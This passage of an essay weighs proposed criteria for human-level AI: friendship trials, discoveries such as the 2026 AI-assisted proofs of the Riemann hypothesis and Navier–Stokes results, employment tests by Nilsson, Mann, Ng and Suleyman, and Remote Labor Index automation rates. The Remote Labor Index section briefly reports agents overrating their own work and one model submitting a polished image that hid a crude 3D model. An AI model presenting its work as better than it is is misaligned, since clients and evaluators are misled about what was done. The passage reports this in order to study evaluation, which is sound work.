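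| Disagreement | The participant argues for a plan with a serious flaw | Point out the flaw, resist mere pressure and give way to a good argument |
| Repair | The partner lets the participant down | Work out what went wrong, make amends and not repeat it |

Raters who don't know which partners are human mark each episode as a success or a failure. The participants' affection for their partners doesn't count. The AI passes if, for each of the four kinds of episode, the data rule out a success rate 10 or more percentage points below the human partners'. A small sample would make this test harder to pass, whereas it made passing easier in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

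If human partners succeed 80% of the time and the four results are independent, an AI that is exactly as good would pass the whole test about 91% of the time. An AI that is 10 percentage points worse on just one of the four would pass less than 3% of the time. A pass would therefore be strong evidence that a system can do its part in a friendship, at least at a distance, and that it has a working long-term memory. It would be much weaker evidence that the system could do a scientist's or an accountant's work, because many people who are good friends can't do those jobs.

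A human-level system might still fail as a friend because of how its developer set it up. For example, if it could speak only when spoken to, it could not keep a promise to ring someone on the morning of their operation.

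## Discoveries as evidence

Outsiders can check a discovery, whereas they can seldom judge how good a friendship is. Discoveries also avoid the problem of drilling, because nobody can train a system on an answer nobody has. By contrast, the setters of a mathematics benchmark such as FrontierMath already know the answers. In its simplest form, the criterion is that an AI system has reached human level if it discovers something new and important by itself. Proposals differ over what counts as new and how much the system must do unaided.

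### From surprising output to an artificial scientist

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A system passes if it produces something and its designers cannot explain how, even after studying its design and stored knowledge. The system must be able to repeat the process, which rules out results caused by a hardware fault. The AGI Society lists the Lovelace test among proposed tests of general intelligence.

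This was a demanding standard when programmers wrote every rule by hand. A language model's developers choose a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers automatically. They cannot explain in detail why the model wrote a particular limerick, so even a bad limerick technically meets the definition, and the test now measures the designers' ignorance at least as much as the system's originality.

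Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0, which he described to MIT Technology Review. A judge asks the system for a story, poem or drawing that meets certain criteria, such as a drawing of a poodle climbing the Empire State Building. The criteria get harder each round until the system fails, and its score is the number of rounds it passed. Riedl thinks it is futile to set a threshold for intelligence, and a score avoids the need for one. But the judge supplies the idea, and the system can score well without discovering anything about the world.

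The Nobel Turing Challenge, proposed by the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, aims to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous system that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. It is also a Turing test of whether anyone could tell the system's research from that of the best human scientists. A prize committee has no product to sell, unlike a company announcing its own results, but it often waits decades to see whether a discovery lasts.

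Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew early in the twentieth century and testing whether it finds general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody could dispute the importance of a success. But a few sentences of later physics in the training text would spoil the test. Asking the system for a better theory of gravity would also do part of Einstein's work for it, because he chose the problem himself, against the advice of Max Planck, a leading physicist of the time.

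In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett goes further and defines AGI as an artificial scientist. He understands intelligence as the ability to adapt, and an artificial scientist has to act on its own, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. These abilities are not limited to professional scientists, since a child who works out how a latch opens is using all of them.

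### The record of 2026

AI systems contributed to several major results in mathematics and computer science between September and November 2026. Most of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

| Result | What it establishes | Made by | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | A smooth flow can break down | An unreleased OpenAI model | 8 September |
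| Local smoothing | A limit on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI models | 26 October |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | A theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined | An OpenAI system | 26 October |
| Riemann hypothesis | A limit on how irregular the prime numbers are | Levent Alpöge and an unreleased Claude model | 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | A smooth flow can break down by itself | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy AI help | 20 November |
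| Minimum spanning trees | A fast way to find the cheapest network, without random choices | GPT-6.2 Astra and three computer scientists | 23 November |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a singularity using 10,000 agents directed by its mathematicians. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes the singularity as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks.

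OpenAI had the model try all six unsolved Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and its researcher Noam Brown said they hadn't expected it to solve any. It solved one in September, which is remarkable for problems this hard but doesn't show how reliable the model is.

OpenAI's proof needs a smooth outside force to push the fluid. In November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, proved the stronger result that a fluid can break down without one. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then used rigorous arguments to turn it into an exact one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*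 (2026), dated 4 December, announces no award for either problem. The institute's rules require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness, and it says its evaluation is unhurried.

The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

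The Yang–Mills result is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. It requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but they objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

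### Counting primes and connecting towns

A prime is a whole number above one that is divisible only by one and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but they appear irregularly. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how large such errors can be.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the technical version. A certain function encodes the primes, and the hypothesis is that all the points where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld worked out what this would mean for counting. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* is always less than

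√x × ln x ÷ 8π

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. That is about 550 when *x* is a million. When *x* is 10²⁰, it is about 18 billion, in a count of more than two quintillion. Computers could test this for one number after another but never for all of them. Now that the hypothesis has a proof, Schoenfeld's limit holds for them all.

Minimum spanning trees are easier to picture. Suppose a company wants to connect three towns by cable, and the possible links cost 3, 4 and 5. It should build the first two, because the third would only complete a loop. For any number of towns, the company can consider the links from cheapest to most expensive and skip any that would complete a loop. But this requires sorting the links, and sorting twice as many takes slightly more than twice as much work. An ideal method would run in linear time, with work growing only in proportion to the number of links.

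David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method in the 1990s that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. Nobody knew whether a deterministic method, which makes no random choices, could do as well until Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November 2026. Their result matters because it settles what is possible. It will save practically nobody any time, because in 2000 Bernard Chazelle had already come so close to linear time that the difference would not be noticeable on any network small enough to fit in a computer.

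### How much of the work was the machine's

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Alpöge did more. In the statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, he says that he planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline of the advances begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a rival's system contributed too. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a comparison between his months of expert guidance and OpenAI's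 October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. (The release contained 706 significant results by the count in Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.)

It is useful to judge a system's ability by asking what would have happened without the people involved. A leading number theorist may have been essential to the Riemann proof, but the spanning tree algorithm apparently needed very little human thought. The algorithm is therefore better evidence that an AI system can make a discovery by itself, even though it is less famous and was much easier to find.

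That question is harder to answer for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that it launched its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even a false rumour of that kind could encourage a company to spend millions of dollars on a problem it would otherwise have left alone.

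Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its products, and says he got no answer. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the model was trained on the drafts, the result would be weaker evidence of originality, although the drafts did not contain a finished Navier–Stokes proof.

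When the pair announced similar breakdowns for other fluid equations in September, Tao (2026) traced their method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates. Clay's prize rules, in a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), let the institute recommend a share of the award for whoever did the earlier work on which a solution crucially depends. Human discoveries also depend on earlier ideas, so borrowing a method doesn't disqualify a machine, but less of the discovery is then evidence of the machine's own inventiveness.

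Different systems may also do different parts of the work. An unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise it by translating it into Lean and checking it. The AGI Society points out that one system may not have all the abilities that several systems show between them. This matters because OpenAI's president had named Astra when he said that AGI was here, but Astra did not find the proof.

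The number of agents raises a similar difficulty. A fair comparison would be with a large, well-funded institute rather than one mathematician. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of non-stop work in total. The actual total was smaller because OpenAI started with about 100 agents and added more.

A paper's author list is a poor guide to an AI's ability. OpenAI lists only itself on its Navier–Stokes manuscript. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this hides which contributions came from earlier mathematicians, OpenAI's staff and its agents. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, as Quanta Magazine reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).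 These conventions determine who gets credit and who is responsible for mistakes. To judge ability, an observer needs the prompts, the drafts and a record of who changed what.

### Discovery without broad ability

Most people never make a discovery that a journal would publish. If a typical adult is the standard, human-level AI doesn't need to make discoveries either, and a system that could do everything a good nurse or lorry driver does might never prove a theorem.

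Making a discovery isn't sufficient evidence of human-level AI either. In 1996 a program called EQP, which could only derive equations from other equations, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of computing. The conjecture, a problem in algebra, had been open since the 1930s. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can't hold a conversation, but it predicts the shapes of proteins so well that Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

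The language models behind the results of 2026 are much broader than EQP or AlphaFold, so it is reasonable to ask how far their mathematical ability extends. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most obviously named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming it in advance makes it better evidence, because nobody could have chosen it after seeing that AI found it easy. The result also surprised expert forecasters, who, Williams reports, had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%.

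Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A system working in Lean, for example, can try thousands of arguments and learn at once which steps are valid. Lean can't check whether a eulogy is in good taste or a reorganisation will demoralise a department, and people who can judge these things may take months to do so. Williams therefore raises the possibility of AI that solves the toughest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. The 2026 results are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but they don't rule out this possibility, so they are only weak evidence of ability at things that nobody can check quickly.

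### Choosing a problem worth solving

People had chosen all the famous problems in the table. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the institute's problems as fundamental challenges, "not arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords". Anyone who works on one can rely on the judgement of generations of mathematicians that it is important.

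Solving a hard problem does take judgement. Proving a long theorem requires repeatedly deciding which smaller claims are worth proving, and by Alpöge's account Claude was very good at this. But Claude had a fixed goal and could use Lean to check whether each claim was true, whereas a scientist choosing a project for the next three years has neither advantage.

*TASTE* (2026) tests something closer to that kind of choice. Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra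 scored below it.

That is the same model that produced the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, so finding solutions and judging proposals seem to be separable abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, also found in November that models struggled to pick out the key findings in its own research tasks. However, the proposals in TASTE were about AI safety, so a model might still judge mathematical problems well. TASTE's labels also record which proposals experts preferred, not which projects turned out better. If people agree with those labels only 77% of the time, TASTE partly measures agreement with a particular group's preferences.

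It would be a stronger test to let the system choose its own problems and to judge the results years later. Researchers could give it the literature of a field and a fixed budget, have it carry out ten projects, and mix the resulting papers with ten from human groups that had the same budget. Five years later, specialists who didn't know which papers were the system's would rate how much each had mattered. The drawback is that the system would be long out of date by then.

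### Proof and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

Ten weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis became the clearest example of what worried them. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Users of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed within a day that the code proves exactly the statement that experts had vetted (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several independent checking programs accepted the proof. But according to Romero (*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.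 It Will Change Everything*, 2026), an attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no person can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The checks have addressed the doubt about correctness nearly as well as anyone could wish. The complaint about understanding still stands, and it gives mathematicians good reason to want more than a certificate of correctness.

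It is less clear that a lack of human understanding counts against the machine, because a brilliant person might also prove something that nobody else could follow for years. But that person could normally explain the main idea to a colleague, and the unreadable write-up suggests that Claude could not yet do the same for the whole proof. This may change quickly. In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster had an almost unreadable AI-generated proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By November, with heavy AI assistance, they had a readable proof of a stronger result.

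Alpöge reports that Claude suggested repeating one step of the argument √*X* times to estimate a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Number theorists could question Claude as Turing's oral examiner would, asking why that number works and what would go wrong with a smaller one. A good answer would provide evidence of understanding, which 17 million correct lines cannot do.

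## Holding a job as the criterion

Employment is a more ordinary standard for human-level AI than discovery, because most adults hold a job at some point but most never make a discovery. Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. In his later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) restates that programs must be able to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

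Nilsson meant his test to cover every kind of paid work. In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) took 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he asked in reply what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

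### One system that can learn any job

Nilsson required only the ability to automate jobs, whether or not anyone had automated them, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay from 2023, adds that the number of displaced workers would rise long after AI gained this ability, because employers are slow to change and may distrust an AI with an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses.

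Nilsson's fraction doesn't depend on how many programs do the work, so 1,500 programs, each useless outside its own job, could score 100%. To rule this out, he asked for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any job. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote him in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and give IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as their example of what this excludes. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have required so much reprogramming that they compare it to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

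In 1996 Nilsson set a similar challenge for a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building. The robot must work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. The people in the building know only what sensors and limbs it has, so they will ask for things its programmers never thought of, and it will have to learn how to do them.

Current language models are much closer to this than Watson was, because a user can give one a new kind of work just by describing it. But following a description is only the start of learning a job, since a good employee is much better after six months than on the first day.

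### Tasks, projects and jobs

Nilsson's list includes "lodging manager". Answering a guest's complaint is a task, a single piece of work with a clear end. Refurbishing 20 rooms by June is a project, a set of tasks leading to a specified result. Managing the hotel is a job, which has no end and which nobody fully specifies. The manager learns over the months which supplier delivers late. She coordinates the cleaners with the front desk and answers to the owner if someone finds a fire door locked. When several problems arise at once, she has to choose which to deal with, and the most important may be one that nobody has reported.

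Researchers often estimate how much of a job AI could do by splitting it into tasks. In an example from *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified six tasks in a public-sector job advert and estimated the share of each that current AI could perform. Regular reporting on staffing topics scored 0.6, building automated tools 0.5 and gathering requirements 0.3, while the three tasks that involved dealing with people scored 0.2 each. The average is a third, but every task would still need a person, so AI would score zero if only whole tasks or whole jobs counted.

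The result also depends on what counts as acceptable work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) sensibly counts work as acceptable if a supervisor, client or regulator would find it satisfactory without a person redoing or substantially revising it. This rule allows a brief check, since supervisors check human work too.

Even with a good rule, adding up tasks leaves out what connects them. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a week and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 36% of its weeks will be error-free. A person with the same error rate could still be a valued employee if she noticed her mistakes and corrected them before they did harm, but she would get no credit for that in a test that marks each task separately. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that all jobs contain subtle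 work that goes unnoticed, and criticises Nilsson's test for counting only visible, paid jobs. The criticism is fair, since bringing up a child takes a wider range of abilities than most of the jobs on his list.

### Who judges, for how long and on what sample

Employers usually choose people by interview. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that interviews are hopeless for judging AI, because a few good answers don't show that a machine has related abilities. Several people have therefore proposed testing AI systems on the work itself.

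Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025. According to the transcript, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he didn't invent it. An employer contracts an agent to do a particular job for a month or three months. If the employer decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. Testers repeat this for a "market basket" of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once machines could pass for about half of the jobs, weighted by money. Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect on the economy and society. In the interview, Mann said that the exact threshold doesn't matter much and that he tends to avoid the term AGI, although Lenny's Newsletter advertised this as a test for AGI.

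Not telling employers which workers are machines keeps prejudice out of their decisions, but it also requires machines to imitate people, which Nilsson wanted to get rid of. An agent that finished a week's work in an hour, for example, would have to hide its speed. It would be simpler to tell managers which workers are machines and ask whose contracts they would renew at the same price, although this would let some prejudice back in.

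The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a shorter trial with a stricter standard. A judge designs several days of work, which a machine or a skilled professional does using a computer with internet access and video calls. The work might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person. Developers don't know the job beforehand, so they can't tune a system for it as they can for a published benchmark.

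The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II*, describes two workers in detail instead of proposing a test procedure. One is a robot that cares for an ageing man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to understand him as he loses words, help him in the bathroom without hurting him, and stop treating his grandchild as a baby once she has become a doctor. If he wets the bed and asks the robot not to tell his children, it must decide whether to respect his wishes. The other is a disembodied planner that designs a hospital's dialysis ward and explains its choices to the client. Brooks asks readers to imagine that no such ward has ever existed, so the planner can't copy one.

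In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed judging an AI by whether it can make money. He would give a system $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. People could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign contracts, but the AI would do the rest.

| Proposal | Judge | Length | Work | Standard |
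|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Not specified | Not specified | All paid jobs | Acceptable work |
| Mann | An employer | One to three months | A basket of jobs | The employer would hire it |
| Ng | A judge who designs the work | Several days | An undisclosed remote job | As good as a skilled person |
| Brooks | Not specified | Years, for the care robot | Two demanding jobs | As good as a person in the role |
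| Suleyman | The market | A few months | One online business | $1 million |

Ng's test is the best of these for showing how broad a system's abilities are, because different judges can repeat it cheaply with very different jobs. It is too short to show whether a system keeps learning or can handle the consequences of its decisions. Mann's test would begin to show this, and Brooks's care robot would show far more, but only after many years.

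A claim about half of all jobs also needs a large sample. If a system passes in 10 of 20 randomly chosen jobs, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 400 jobs, each with a trial of at least a month.

### Counting jobs or counting wages

"Half of all jobs" can mean several things. In a hypothetical town with four occupations, an AI system has passed Mann's test in two.

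| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Total wages | AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 400 | $30,000 | $12 million | No |
| Care assistant | 300 | $30,000 | $9 million | No |
| Accountant | 200 | $80,000 | $16 million | Yes |
| Software developer | 100 | $130,000 | $13 million | Yes |

The system passes in two of the four occupations (50%). Those occupations account for 300 of the town's 1,000 workers (30%) and $29 million of its $50 million in wages (58%). The town has crossed the threshold for transformative AI by Mann's measure, although 70% of its workers do jobs that the AI can't. If the system could instead do only the jobs of the shop and care assistants, it would cover 70% of workers but only 42% of wages, and would not reach the threshold.

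Weighting by wages suits Mann's purpose of predicting economic effects. It is a poor guide to how closely a system matches people, because pay depends on scarcity as well as on how much ability a job takes. The AI can also change wages itself. Suppose competition from the AI halves the pay of accountants and developers, and nothing else changes. Their share of the town's wages falls from 58% to 41%, so the AI drops below the threshold without losing any ability. Fixing the weights at the wages of a year before the AI arrived would prevent this.

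### When the job changes

Machines seldom take over a job exactly as people did it. Ernest Davis, who helped design the Winograd schema contest, points out that a new technology often transforms the whole process. "Dishwasher" is on Nilsson's list, but the machine called a dishwasher cleans plates by spraying them in a sealed box, without hands or any information about where the plates belong. Farming changed on a much larger scale, though no tractor had human-level intelligence. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, mostly because of new technology.

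These cases count against measuring displacement, but they count less against testing whether a system can do the job as it stands. Nilsson's errand-running robot had to work in a building not specially equipped for robots. A similar rule for other jobs would exclude the dishwasher.

A harder problem is that the job can change during the test. Autor argues that automating some tasks raises the value of those left to people. An accountant whose software does the bookkeeping may spend her time advising clients, and "accountant" may soon mean someone who gives advice. If this happened everywhere, jobs would always consist of whatever AI couldn't do, and an AI system could do more work every year yet keep scoring close to zero. Testers could keep two lists, one of jobs as they were in a fixed year and one of jobs as they are now. Progress on the old list would show what AI had learned to do,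 and the new list would show what it still couldn't.

### Bodies, licences and ordinary people

At least eight of Nilsson's 22 example jobs are plainly manual, such as small engine repairer and hand packer. A system without a robot body can't do any of these eight, so they belong on the list only if "human-level" includes physical work. Ng's test excludes them because it takes place entirely through a computer.

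A licence is a different kind of obstacle, because a system without one may still be able to do the job. Testers can let the system do the work while a licensed person takes responsibility, as Utah did with acne prescriptions. They then need to record how often that person changed the result.

The most serious objection, which MIRI acknowledged about vocational exams, is that probably no single person could pass them all. The philosophers whose argument Daily Nous summarises warn against demanding more of machines than of people. *Beyond the Turing Test* recommends comparing an AI with the people who normally do the work, who are usually better at it than the average person. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a firm could use the AI, but across all jobs it sets a standard far above what a typical adult could meet.

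Nilsson's idea of an educable system suggests a fairer test of whether an AI has reached the level of a typical adult. Testers could draw 20 jobs at random from the jobs most adults can learn within three months. They would give the AI and a group of adults the same training in each job, then have managers judge them all after a further three months. The AI would need to do about as well as the typical adult across the 20 jobs, but it wouldn't need to do jobs that take longer to learn, such as geographer.

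### Luck and narrow skill

Suleyman's test is especially vulnerable to luck. A bet at fair odds turns $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten. If ten companies each let a system stake everything on one fashionable product at those odds, there is a 65% chance that at least one will reach $1 million. Any company that succeeds will announce its result, but the others probably won't. Many capable people would also fail the test. If a human-level system succeeded 20% of the time, it would be only twice as likely to succeed as a system that gambled, so a success would favour human-level ability over gambling by a factor of only 2, even if the testers published every attempt.

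Testers could reduce the effect of luck by giving the system 50 shops, giving 50 human sellers the same starting money, and comparing the typical profit. Suleyman expects the system to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run advertising, but it could still make the money without doing any of this. A program that was good only at spotting underpriced trainers and reselling them might do better than one that could run a whole company. Suleyman partly accepts this point, since he says his test is about what an AI can achieve and not whether it is "intelligent as such". The test would give better evidence of human-level ability if the business changed each time, because it would be much harder to explain by luck or a single skill how one system made money from a shoe shop, a translation agency and a summer music festival.

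## How much paid work AI systems can do

Trials of whole jobs take months, so researchers mostly test AI systems on projects and single tasks. In one project, a client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean plan with dimensions, furniture options, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The test is whether an AI system can do the work as well as a professional who has already completed it.

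### Freelance projects

The floor plan is one of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the finished work. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

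An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they ordered, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

The researchers excluded work that they could not hand over in a folder and judge on a screen, including physical work, work that involves dealing with clients (such as tutoring), and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded some ordinary programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser. This left 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and the projects lean towards visual and audio work, such as product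 designs, animations and music.

The best automation rate has risen quickly. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| System | Results from | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
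| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figures come from comparisons that Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Fable 5's 15.8% comes from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Some early reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% instead. American export controls had interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model at the time.

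Fable 5.2's rate, measured on 240 projects, has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Its lead over the other models is real, but the one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could be chance.

Some of the rise between October and July came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* that the first agents had an hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software installed. Few people could design an apartment in those conditions, so the original 2.5% probably understated what the models could do. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor if they needed one.

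The July tests also added what the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls a worker-critic loop. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a second agent acts as a demanding client, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking everything against the brief. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the project reaches its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

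The loop is a fair addition because no person helps the system, and employers value the ability to find and fix one's own mistakes. With the loop, the scores measure a model together with its tools and budget.

### Who can mark the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed about as many projects from four earlier systems as human evaluators had, around 3%. They then used it on two newer models.

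| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people passed 15, so it accepted at least 28 that people rejected. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they could do.

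In the bathroom example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was a crude, misshapen block with no surface detail. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around inside it, and current agents are particularly bad at operating such programs. Newer models also make work that looks better at a glance, so a judge that only glances at it becomes too generous as models improve.

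People are better judges, though the agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But the early agents failed almost every project, and two evaluators who each approved 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a more useful check now that the best system passes two projects in five.

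### What a person would score

A human professional would not score 100% either, so 41.3% does not necessarily mean less than half of human level. If two equally good freelancers both did all 240 projects, each would do at least as well as the other on at least half of them, and on more than half if some were ties, so each would score between 50% and 100%. A typical freelancer might score less, because the researchers discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected, some of them because the work was not good enough.

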